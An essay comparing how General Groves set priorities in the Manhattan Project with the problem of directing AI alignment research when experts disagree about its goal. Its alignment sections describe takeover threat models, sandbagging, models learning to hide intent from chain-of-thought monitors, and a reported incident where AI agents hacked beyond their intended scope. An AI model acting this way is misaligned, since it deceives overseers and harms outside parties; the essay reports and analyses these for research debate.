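# Central direction of AI alignment research when experts disagree about the goal

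## How Groves set priorities in the Manhattan Project

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as they should. Researchers study how to train models to behave as people want, how to detect when a model has learned something else, and how to keep control of systems that may outperform their overseers. They disagree about how AI systems should behave and which systems to focus on, from chatbots that follow instructions badly to future machines that might take power from people.

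Somebody has to decide which of these problems get money, people and computing power, and in what order. This is called agenda-setting, and in alignment it happens at many companies, foundations, universities and government institutes at once. Writers occasionally propose putting one person in charge, and their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb under General Leslie Groves. Groves was a director in the full sense, one person with authority to start, stop and rank lines of research across a whole programme.

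Samuel Hammond made such a proposal in Politico in May 2023 and gave the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond wants the US government to compel the leading AI companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, in a joint venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The government would build secure data centres with no connection to outside networks and train models there that are too risky or too unprofitable for a private firm. It would also give outside scientists large models to study, and run a cloud platform for its own systems. Hammond says little about priorities except that the existing alignment organisations should have significant input into them, or that the government should recruit those organisations to run the effort. He proposes no test for whether the research has succeeded.

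A year earlier, van Merwijk (2022) had sketched a similar project in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, with a budget in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. Van Merwijk did not argue that the project was likely or desirable, and doubted that it would work in the intellectual conditions of 2022. Van Merwijk thought that even very large sums would not be enough, because too few people shared an understanding of the problem and there was no roadmap that forty well-funded scientists could follow to a solution in a few years. Van Merwijk agreed with a reader who commented that the theory of the atomic bomb had been considerably more advanced in 1942.

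Groves had money and authority, which a government could give an alignment project immediately. He also had something else, which is clearest in how he and the people around him made particular decisions.

### From the uranium committee to a director

The American effort began without a director or an agreed aim. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project* that in October 1939 President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and asked Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards to head an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940. That June the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium group. University scientists still did most of the work, mainly with money from private foundations,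 and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, pushed for faster progress.

The work was slow, and nobody had decided what the uranium was for. When Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review in spring 1941, a panel under the physicist Arthur Compton named three possible products: radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a reactor to drive naval vessels in three or four years, and a bomb at some indeterminate date after the start of 1945. A further review in July supported the research on scientific grounds but offered no prospect of immediate application. These reviews gave Bush little basis for setting priorities. Each product would also have needed its own success criterion, the test by which people judge whether a programme has met its goal. A ship's reactor can be large and release its energy slowly, but a bomb with either property would be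 useless.

British scientists supplied the specific estimates that the American reviews had lacked. Days after the July review, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. The committee estimated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in roughly two years. In October Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and at what cost. By the following spring, in Gosling's account, the effort had gone from too little money and no deadlines to a clear goal, plenty of money and too little time. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, extracted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), Groves writes that the Army's leaders became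 involved when the project's military purpose "became governing". Groves himself joined a few months later, so he never had to choose the goal.

The organisation took longer to settle. Bush's new Office of Scientific Research and Development had absorbed the uranium committee as its Section S-1, and in December 1941 Conant announced an all-out effort with Compton, Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey as programme chiefs. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, nobody had formally consulted the section about the reorganisation, though most of its members strongly favoured it. In May 1942 the section's leaders had to advise on four ways of making bomb material. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and the fourth used a reactor, then called a pile, to make the new element plutonium. They recommended pushing all four as fast as possible. Gosling says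 they did this because they could not identify a front-runner. Conant had given Bush a better reason in a letter quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). He wrote that anyone who discarded methods that early might unknowingly be betting on the slower horse.

That summer the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction, while a six-man S-1 Executive Committee (Conant, Briggs, the three chiefs and the engineer Eger Murphree) kept control of the university research. No one could settle disputes between the soldiers and the scientists. Colonel James Marshall, the first Army head, delayed buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army put Groves, the engineer who oversaw the Pentagon's construction, in charge of the whole project, and within two days he had moved to obtain the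 site.

Bush placed a Military Policy Committee above Groves, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's own office. IndustryWeek's *Timeless Lessons from the Manhattan Project* (2015) quotes a passage in which Groves calls three members ideal because he could keep them informed and readily get their advice. His biographer Robert Norris says in the Nuclear Museum's *Meet General Groves* that he also had the unqualified support of the President, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, unlimited Treasury funds, and the pick of any scientist or engineer he needed. To lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, Groves chose Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist with little administrative experience, left-wing sympathies and no Nobel Prize.

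### Means, goals and evidence

Two people on a research programme may disagree about means, or which route will reach a result they both want. They may disagree about the goal, or which result would count as success. Or they may share the goal but disagree about evidence, because one thinks a certain experiment shows that a route works and the other denies that any experiment of that sort could show it.

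A director needs to know whether people disagree about the means, the goal or the evidence. Disagreement about means tends to end when somebody builds a working version. A dispute about the goal can outlast any number of results, because no experiment can establish what people ought to want. When people dispute the evidence, more of the same evidence may not change anyone's mind.

Disputes about evidence are milder where a field has a paradigm, meaning the shared concepts, methods and standards by which its members recognise good work. The nuclear physicists of 1942 had one, though there was a great deal they did not know. On 5 October Groves asked Compton's group in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was. He expected an answer like 25 or 50 per cent. They told him it was correct to within a factor of ten. In the passage Lenfle quotes, he compared himself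 to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. A fuller version, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, adds that the discussion rested on completely unproven hypotheses, and that all the other participants seemed to be in complete agreement on them. Although the physicists did not know how much material a bomb would need, they knew what quantity they were estimating and how somebody would eventually measure it.

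### The centrifuge

In September 1942, Groves made it clear that he wanted the routes narrowed by the end of the year to those that promised a bomb soonest. One candidate was the centrifuge, which Jesse Beams was developing at the University of Virginia. It separates isotopes by weight in a fast-spinning cylinder. Many scientists had thought it the best hope, and it had received much of the early money for isotope separation.

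The centrifuge had mechanical problems. By one estimate the project would need tens of thousands of the machines, and the engineering firm Westinghouse could not stop vibration from breaking parts of its model. Conant told Bush in late October that the centrifuge would probably be dropped. On 12 November the Military Policy Committee cancelled it on the recommendation of Groves and Conant, and the S-1 Executive Committee ratified the decision two days later. The remaining methods went to full-scale plants without a pilot stage.

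The limited disagreement came largely from rivalry. Every laboratory knew that the November meetings would choose among them, and each promoted its own machine. The S-1 Executive Committee considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic separators until Conant talked its members out of it. In an interview with Stephane Groueff, in the archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves also complained that people at Virginia had worked academic hours and taken vacations. Their hours had no bearing on the physics of centrifuges, but Groves wanted the quickest route and had some reason to consider them.

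Groves may have chosen wrongly among the enrichment methods. A commenter on van Merwijk's post, sanxiyn, points out that the centrifuge is now the preferred method and thinks it could have produced a bomb about a year earlier. The one-year figure is a novelist's guess, and it depends on a better centrifuge design that nobody had in 1942. But if the guess is right, Groves made a mistake by his own standard, and Beams, Lawrence and Conant could all have recognised it, because they all judged methods by how soon they would produce a bomb.

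### Plutonium

The experts disagreed much more about plutonium. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plant, but its managers told him that nobody yet knew whether the chain reaction would work. They said that mass production by 1945 was the best case, and thought even that was unlikely. British scientists also raised serious doubts about getting plutonium out of a pile.

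Compton, whose Chicago laboratory was designing the pile, wrote to Groves that successful production was 99 per cent likely and a successful bomb 90 per cent likely, with the first delivery in 1944 and a bomb a month in 1945. In his memoir, extracted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the* (2025), Groves calls this by far the most optimistic estimate he received before the first explosion, and "not at all justified by the existing knowledge". The low end of the range is less well documented. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of the memoir reports that another expert saw only a 1 per cent chance, but does not name the expert.

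Groves spent several days on the British objections with a group that included Lawrence and Oppenheimer. He then sent Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around the laboratories with three men from DuPont. The review was not fully independent, because Groves had put the DuPont men on the committee partly to draw their company into the project. But DuPont would have to make the process work, so its men had a motive to look for problems. The committee reported favourably on plutonium. It was less favourable about Lawrence's electromagnetic plant, and Conant objected because he thought uranium was the more likely weapon material. They settled on a compromise.

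Groves instructed DuPont to begin design and construction on 1 December 1942, the day before Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. By Groves's own account, even that proved fairly little, since the pile ran on slow neutrons and a bomb would need fast ones, and nobody had shown that a pile could produce plutonium in quantity. The Military Policy Committee had already approved going to full scale, and on 28 December Roosevelt authorised the whole programme, which eventually cost more than $2 billion.

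Estimates of the chance that the plutonium route would work ran from 1 to 99 per cent, but Groves could go ahead without finding out who was right. He had uranium as a second route, and because he valued time above money, a modest chance of a faster bomb justified a very large plant. He also knew that the result would settle the disagreement, since in two or three years both optimists and pessimists could see whether the project had produced kilograms of plutonium.

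Groves and his scientists still had some friction over evidence. In the Groueff interview, Groves said that an academic scientist gains as much by proving something impossible as by proving it possible, but that a proof of impossibility was no use to anyone on the project. "It had to be done," he said, so when one method failed, they had to look for another. He was changing which results his scientists got credit for, but not their standards for judging whether a result was true.

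Choices of this kind were also easy to reverse. Groves remembered arriving in Chicago to find five proposals for cooling the pile and narrowing them to two by the end of the morning, with helium the favourite. In Gosling's milder version, Groves gave the laboratory a week, said that a wrong decision was better than none, and let Compton work out the compromise. Whichever account is more accurate, the project later abandoned helium. Fermi's calculations came out better than anyone had expected, which made water cooling feasible, and in February 1943 DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt reluctantly chose the Chicago scientists' water-cooled design over his own company's.

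### Implosion

Los Alamos's assignment was stated in one sentence of the laboratory's opening lectures, which Lenfle quotes. The laboratory was to produce a practical military weapon, a bomb powered by a fast-neutron chain reaction. The favoured design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core squeeze it until the reaction starts. William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of ordnance, gave implosion a low priority. He did not get along with Seth Neddermeyer, who tested it in relative obscurity. Implosion's standing rose in late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a faster and more even squeeze would need less material and that the material could be less pure. Oppenheimer then put Parsons's deputy, George Kistiakowsky, on the problem.

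The argument ended when physicists measured how often plutonium atoms split spontaneously. Each split releases neutrons, and if there are too many splits, the reaction starts before the two pieces in the gun have met and the bomb fizzles. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor would contain more of the isotope responsible. The first reactor-made samples reached Los Alamos in April 1944, and their rate of spontaneous fission was five times that of earlier samples from a cyclotron. The physicists repeated the measurements until July and got the same result. Lenfle reports that the conclusion was clear to Groves, Oppenheimer and their colleagues, and on 17 July they stopped work on the plutonium gun.

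Oppenheimer chose the next step and reorganized the laboratory within two weeks, creating one division under Robert Bacher to design an implosion bomb and another under Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. Parsons moved to overall construction and delivery. Success remained in doubt because nobody had ever produced an inward collapse as symmetrical as the bomb required. In August, Groves promised the Army Chief of Staff implosion weapons by mid-1945 only if the experiments went well. They did, and the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 showed that the design worked.

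The plutonium gun had been the laboratory's first priority, and the project had spent millions of dollars on plutonium. Such commitments can lead to lock-in, where a field keeps to one approach, whatever its merits, because switching has become difficult. Los Alamos avoided this for two reasons that do not always hold. A small group had kept working on the alternative, and the evidence against the gun was a number that the gun's advocates accepted.

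### How far people agreed on the goal

Each of these decisions concerned means. It does not follow that everyone on the project wanted the same thing.

The physicist Edward Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use a fission bomb to set off a far larger fusion explosion. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Manhattan Project* quotes Robert Serber, another Los Alamos physicist, who had defined the aim as getting "as much energy from the explosion as we can". By that standard alone, Teller had a case. But the bomb also had to be ready for the war, and Oppenheimer judged that the Super would not be. He let Teller work on it anyway and brought Rudolf Peierls into the theory group to fill the gap. Oppenheimer lost some of a gifted physicist's time to the dispute, but the requirements for the fission bomb did not change.

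Other disputes were moral and political. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos late in 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck, with Seaborg and Leo Szilard among its members, warned that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place would start an arms race. The scientific advisers to the government's Interim Committee, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence, disagreed. This serious disagreement about what the bomb was for did not extend to whether a given device was a working bomb, which even the demonstration proposed by Franck's committee required.

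The deadline was the least precise part of the criterion. In a comment on van Merwijk's post, sanxiyn defines success as building a bomb before the end of the war in Europe and concludes that the project failed. Van Merwijk replies that the better test is whether the Americans built one before an Axis power did, and that by this test they succeeded. Groves could leave the question open because he had to hurry under any version of the deadline.

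Groves said the project succeeded because authority and responsibility had stayed together and because nobody directly involved, as Global Security Review's *Now It Can Be Told* quotes him, "ever had any doubt about what he was supposed to do". He meant individual tasks: he made sure that each person understood his own part "and nothing more", and many workers learned from the radio, after Hiroshima, what they had been making. Of the project's hundred thousand people, only the few who ranked the research had to agree on its goal. Roosevelt and Bush had in effect chosen the test they used before Groves arrived, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from reopening the question.

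## What experts disagree about when they speak of alignment

The scientists Groves directed on the Manhattan Project could disagree about plutonium and still agree on the project's goal, because all of them would recognize a working bomb. Alignment researchers have no such shared test, so two of them may each believe they are making AI more aligned while one undoes the other's work.

*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the disagreement to the word "alignment" itself. Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to. Each pair of answers is a conception of alignment. The paper concentrates on three conceptions and acknowledges that others exist.

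### Three conceptions of alignment

On the conception called Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Anything short of a fully competent answer counts as misalignment, so a vision model that misdescribes a photograph is misaligned. OpenAI's researchers used "aligned" this way in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They wrote that language models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text are not aligned with their users. These researchers align behaviour they can measure on a task with the developers' intentions.

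Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people actually use it, create or worsen harmful social trends. A recommender system can meet the standard of Task Reliability by getting more clicks, exactly as its designers asked, and still be misaligned in this sense because it leaves its users addicted or politically polarised. Researchers who hold this conception study the model along with who uses it, on whom, and within which institutions, and they judge the result by a standard that the developer does not set.

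Takeover Avoidance is mainly about AI systems much more capable than people. Those who worry about takeover argue that training may give a system a goal other than the one its developers intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to acquire it. If the system were also cleverer than its overseers, it would have a reason to hide its goal until they could no longer interfere. On this conception, alignment means that very capable AI does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. Researchers with this worry first used the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and academics and companies later adopted it with other concerns in mind.

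The borrowing started a quarrel. Peli Grietzer described it in *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"* (2024), two years before the conference paper, drawing on Jha's unpublished writing. Grietzer lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem", including preventing takeover, making AI reasoning intelligible, protecting human agency and securing good long-term outcomes. Many mainstream AI researchers think of alignment work as steady progress on reliability. Researchers who fear takeover tend to dismiss that work as capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, under a safety label. Grietzer wants both sides to explain how they think progress on reliability affects the chance of a takeover. That seems right, because if reliable systems also turned out to be safe, the mainstream work would serve both sides' goals.

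### How work on one conception can harm another

The ambiguity of "alignment" does more damage if research on one conception can be harmful for the others, not just useless. Jha and colleagues argue that it sometimes is, and they use two distinctions to explain why.

AI can do harm through incompetence, as when a predictive policing model has learned shallow, biased associations, or through misdirected competence, as when an AI takes power from people. Fear of takeover is always about misdirected competence, whereas people who care about Social Judiciousness may worry about either kind of harm.

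Experts with different goals for alignment can disagree about whether to support work against hallucination, the term for when language models assert things that are untrue, as they sometimes do. Someone who cares about Social Judiciousness has a good reason to fund this work, since a model that repeats misinformation from its training data spreads it further. A developer who wants reliable answers will be just as keen. But a more accurate model is also more competent, and a researcher who fears takeover will ask what else it can now do. If it also understands its own situation better, for example that people are testing it and may retrain it, a model with bad aims could deceive its overseers more effectively. It could also do badly on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This researcher may therefore object to work on hallucination unless it comes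 with specific countermeasures.

The other distinction is between properties people want a system to have and properties they want it to lack. Jha and colleagues concede that there is no logical difference, because "If the system does something, we want it done" is equivalent to "if we do not want something done, the system does not do it." But the two kinds of property differ in how hard they are to check. An engineer can check a wanted ability with a fixed test, such as a set of mathematics problems. Checking that a system lacks unwanted properties would require searching through everything it might do, which nobody can list in advance. A system can also improve on a test while getting worse elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models of a kind trained to do better at things like mathematics, hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on a set of questions about people.

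Task Reliability is about wanted properties, and the other two conceptions are mostly about unwanted ones. This difference matters a great deal for a common safety technique, in which overseers look for signs of bad intent in the "chain of thought" that many models write before they answer. If a developer penalises a model during training for objectionable passages in this reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer planning anything objectionable or by leaving the plan out of the text. Training rewards both equally, because the penalty depends only on the text. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 warning that this kind of training can cause a model "to hide its intent". Someone who judged the model by its visible reasoning would think it had improved, but someone worried about takeover would think it had become more dangerous, because the bad plan might still be there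 and overseers would have lost a way to find it.

Hardly anyone defends sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, but experts can still disagree about how to fix it. A sycophantic model can trap people in their delusions, so a researcher might reasonably train it to push back. To do that well, the model needs a better grasp of the facts, which may include facts about itself. A company whose model overrules its users' beliefs also gains some power over those users, which would trouble people who fear that humans will gradually lose influence to AI and its owners. They might prefer a model that does not judge its users, but such a model would not help users who are deluded.

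Similar conflicts arise among people who share a conception of alignment, such as Social Judiciousness. Researchers found that several companies' facial recognition software, including IBM's, was less accurate on darker-skinned faces, and IBM had tested such software with the New York police. Under that conception, the harm could come from unrepresentative training data, and the remedy would be to collect images of more varied faces. But if the harm comes from what the police do with the software, more varied images would not help, and better accuracy might make things worse.

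### Whether the conceptions mostly agree in practice

Jha and colleagues partly accept the objection that these conflicts are rare and that good safety work usually serves everybody. They find it more plausible than the stronger objection that the conceptions do not compete over technical priorities at all. Filtering training data may help against both takeover and social harm with little loss of useful ability. Evaluation by outsiders can catch an AI that works against human interests, a back door that an unscrupulous developer has planted, or an unreliable product that a company has released too early.

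Some failures also count as misalignment on any conception. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) mentions a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR classed as misalignment. AI agents noted that the attack went beyond what people had intended and carried on regardless. One wrote that its task was impossible otherwise and that its peers were doing the same. The agents went against their developers' intentions, attacked an outside organisation and used access nobody had meant them to have.

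Jha and colleagues reply that "evaluation" covers very different activities. An official who oversees outside audits may order tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the real concern is demographic bias, or the other way round. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for appropriate technical tools, but it does not distinguish between the conceptions when it discusses auditing. Whoever chooses the tests will therefore also choose the conception, perhaps without noticing. Jha and colleagues add that anyone who believes the conceptions broadly agree should argue for that view, and that they have found no such argument in print.

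This reply shifts the burden of proof without showing how common the conflicts are. Jha and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms but have no measurements, which they acknowledge when proposing two studies. One would measure how often work to reduce hallucination also improves the abilities a scheming model would need. The other would test whether models that understand their situation better also become better at sandbagging. If both effects were tiny, the objection would be largely right about the research.

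It would still be of limited help to a director. A project to filter training data and a project to audit for bias do not interfere with each other, but both need money and skilled people, and somebody has to decide which gets them first.

Experts who hold different conceptions of alignment disagree partly about goals and partly about evidence. Jha and colleagues stress the evidence. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another conception must find takeover implausible, which is a factual belief. But a researcher might think takeover quite possible and still put present injustice first, because it is already happening or because nobody knows how to prevent a takeover. The factual disagreement is still large. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown", and the linguist Emily Bender has dismissed worries about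 takeover as nonsense. Some researchers add that speculative risks distract from concrete harms. Jha and colleagues answer that speculation is a matter of degree, since predicting a product's effect on society also takes more guesswork than scoring it on a benchmark. The two sides also seem to read little of each other's work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side.

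### Disagreement among people who fear takeover

A director might hope to avoid all this by hiring only people who fear takeover. They would still not agree on the goal.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, now known as intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Because this definition concerns motives, an AI that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken if it believes the operator likes apples. Under Task Reliability, the same purchase is misalignment. Christiano's definition also leaves out the two large problems of working out what people ought to want and confining an AI whose motives are bad.

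One reader objected that the definition excluded problems that might be just as urgent, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by persuasive AI, and made them look less important. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and regretted writing that the excluded problems were much less urgent. An individual researcher can make that concession easily, but it would be harder for a funding body with "alignment" in its mandate, because it uses its definition to choose which applications to read.

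Some people would rather replace "alignment" with two terms. One proposal uses "aimability" for making an AI do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing what it should aim at. In its analogy, the first is like designing a car's engine and the second is like deciding where to drive, which different people can do without consulting each other much. On this view, technical researchers can work on making AI steerable while philosophers, voters or governments argue about the goals.

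Grietzer doubts that the two jobs can be fully separated. A training method that works well for some goals may work badly for others, so the choice of method can narrow the choice of goal. Early AI systems will also change the economy and public opinion, and people will choose the goals of later systems under those changed conditions. If Grietzer is right, a director who funds steering now and leaves the goals for later is already making some decisions about them.

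Grietzer also criticises an older view, developed around a research group at Berkeley, that the central task is to teach AI what humans value. People are kind and helpful to their friends without knowing everything their friends want, so complete knowledge of someone's values does not seem necessary for good behaviour. It is not sufficient either, because a system could understand human values perfectly and not care about them.

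In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success by results, without requiring the AI to have particular motives. For Carlsmith, an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended. Humanity fails at alignment if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Humanity solves the problem if it prevents this, builds superintelligent AI agents, and can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities.

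There are other ways not to fail. People might avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, and perhaps get most of the benefits from AI that is fast but only somewhat better than human. Or they might handle the problem by building such agents but using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematical research, or only in very restrictive environments. Carlsmith would also give up the benefits if safety required it. These outcomes would count as non-failures even if the AI's motives were bad, so long as it never got the chance to act on them, although such an AI would not be aligned under Christiano's definition.

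Carlsmith rejects several stricter standards that other people use for a solution. One requires methods that stay safe up to the most powerful physically possible AI. Another requires safety measures with so little overhead that careful developers can keep pace with reckless ones. A third requires permanent security against loss of control. The strictest is "complete alignment", in which superintelligent AI fully shares the values that people would hold after unlimited reflection.

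The case for complete alignment assumes that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals with enormous force, and that nobody will be able to contain it, correct it or switch it off. It also assumes that human values are fragile, so a slightly wrong goal, pursued that hard, would leave a future with almost nothing of value. Someone who believes all this will think that only exactly the right values are good enough. Carlsmith takes none of it for granted. He thinks that limits on what an AI can do may help, that simple prohibitions such as a rule against lying may help too, and that people should not give up on being able to correct the system.

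These views would lead a research director to fund very different work. A director who believed that human values are fragile would spend heavily on finding out what people would want after long reflection and how to describe it to a machine. One persuaded by Carlsmith would work on restricting, correcting and shutting down AI systems, and would expect the first safe superintelligent systems to help with the remaining problems.

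Carlsmith admits that solving the problem in this sense would not be enough. One developer might solve it when a rogue AI was already loose, or when more reckless developers held most of the power. An AI serving as a general would not be rogue if it conquered a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders, but someone concerned with Social Judiciousness would hardly call that a success.

Großmann, writing in November 2026, rejects the idea of a solution and argues in three stages. The first is that alignment has no clear target. If people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, they can always say afterwards that they did not intend the outcome. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. Everyone might have called the AI aligned at the time, but if transformers later severely damaged society, people judging by results would have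 to say that the AI had been misaligned all along. So the target has to be fixed beforehand, but human values conflict, change over time, and may change because of AI.

The next question is whether anyone could guarantee that a system meets a fixed target. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, and no finite set of tests covers an unlimited range of situations. Developers also have to train on imperfect stand-ins for what they want, such as human ratings. Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

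Finally, Großmann argues that aligning individual agents does not ensure that the group they form is aligned. One experiment from 2026 used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for Claude. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann grants that this and similar experiments do not show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

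Großmann and Carlsmith conflict less than their wording suggests. The impossibility results concern worst cases, as Großmann acknowledges. They rule out a general guarantee, but Carlsmith asks only that certain systems behave safely given the options they actually have. They could therefore both be right, even though one says alignment is solvable and the other says it is not. The argument about aligned parts is a bigger problem for a director, because it leaves the programme with no endpoint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants to stop all AI development until somebody has solved alignment. If Großmann is right, that may never happen, and the money should go now to monitoring AI's effects and making institutions more resilient.

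### Whether the field lacks a paradigm

Researchers who fear AI takeover often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its members still argue about the foundations. They take the term from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In one online exchange, a participant thought that Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, had helped alignment more than almost anyone else, while another thought the same work was approximately irrelevant. The nuclear physicists of 1942 were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten, but it is hard to imagine them disagreeing about whether Fermi's pile was relevant to building a bomb.

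The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* explains why these disputes may not resolve on their own. Physicists gave up classical mechanics at small scales because experiments on light and heat contradicted its predictions. Rival approaches to alignment make different predictions about AI that is at least as capable as people across many fields, but the essay assumes that nobody has such a system to test. There may also be only one chance to get the first one right. The most optimistic researchers think that a method that works on weaker systems will work on stronger ones, while the most pessimistic think that success on weaker systems is no evidence at all. Most people are somewhere in between, so the same successful experiment may convince one researcher that the problem is solved and not persuade another. Pessimists can always say that the dangerous system is the next one, even as more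 capable models narrow the gap between what researchers can test and what they fear.

The essay recommends that researchers try to agree on whether a given approach, if it succeeded, would have made a real contribution to aligning very capable AI. They need not agree on which approach is most promising. Such agreement would help a director greatly, because the remaining arguments would be about which approach was most likely to work, and Groves often dealt with arguments of that kind.

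Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher, thinks the label "pre-paradigmatic" reflects the people who use it more than the problem. Holtman does not belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has paid for much research on AI risk. Holtman says the term appears almost exclusively on the forums of that movement and of the closely related "rationalist" community. Plenty of researchers choose a paradigm and use it to design a safety mechanism, but their posts on those forums seldom get much praise. Holtman also suspects an incentive. Several of the movement's funding managers have said they want to support pre-paradigmatic research, so the people they fund have a reason never to leave that stage. And anyone who believes that every existing paradigm is hopeless has an excuse to ignore other people's work and to avoid making policy proposals that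 might divide the movement and upset its donors.

Another participant answered that work with an established paradigm, such as reducing bias in datasets, is better defined but may be less relevant to the problem that matters. Holtman replied that the supposedly pre-paradigmatic work also has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense within its own community, and that the established work merely has a larger community behind it, that of machine learning researchers.

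The claims about motives are guesses, and Holtman presents them as a working thesis. The point about tribes is more convincing, since each group does seem to recognise good work by its own standards. It does not make the director's job much easier, because comparing work across groups is as hard with several paradigms and no common standard as it is with no paradigm. But the director could at least ask each group which of its own projects had gone well, and expect a sensible answer. Holtman has also observed that many technical papers on takeover give the question "aligned with whom?" only a sentence or two, while researchers on AI fairness argue about it vigorously. A director who consulted only the takeover researchers might not learn that the question was open.

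### What each conception would put first

A director committed to Task Reliability would be in somewhat the same position as Groves. Success would mean performing well on tasks that developers can specify, so the director could test competing methods on the same tasks and compare the scores. The first priority would be training models to follow instructions and make fewer errors. Researchers would argue about whether the tests measured real ability, but a team could usually tell when its method had done worse than another.

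Social Judiciousness judges success by what happens once people use a model, so no test of the model alone can establish it. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing in which a model sends more police to one district, the police record more crime there because they are present to see it, and the model then sends still more. This can happen even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. A director who held this conception would begin with studies of systems already in use, and would need someone with the standing to say which social trends are harmful.

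Takeover Avoidance has the most awkward criterion, since success means that something never happens. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as a problem of showing absence. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1 per cent may contain the catastrophe, so a good average proves little. Regulators of commercial aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no comparable accident statistics and an AI may behave well because it detects a test. Groves could test a device by exploding it in the desert, but nobody can responsibly stage a takeover to test the safeguards.

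Under this conception, researchers would need ways to detect hidden aims and independent checks on safety claims early on, since without them nobody could tell whether a new training method had succeeded. Navaie's evidence suggests that such independent checks are still uncommon. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was very small and relied on a single reader, but even its generous upper estimate is that little more than a quarter of papers have been independently checked.

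Suppose a laboratory reports a training method that halves a model's false statements. The director who wants Task Reliability would adopt it at once. The director who wants Social Judiciousness would wait to see whether the model's users became better informed. The director who fears takeover would want to know what else the model had become better at, and might refuse to use the method until that was known.

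## Giving the choice to one director

If any of those three directors got the job, people inside the programme would stop arguing about what alignment means, though the argument would continue everywhere else. A director who has to rank research while experts dispute the goal adopts one conception of it, writes that conception into the plans and calls for proposals, and selects people who accept it. The director does not have to persuade researchers who disagree. They can look for funding elsewhere, or apply anyway and keep their doubts to themselves.

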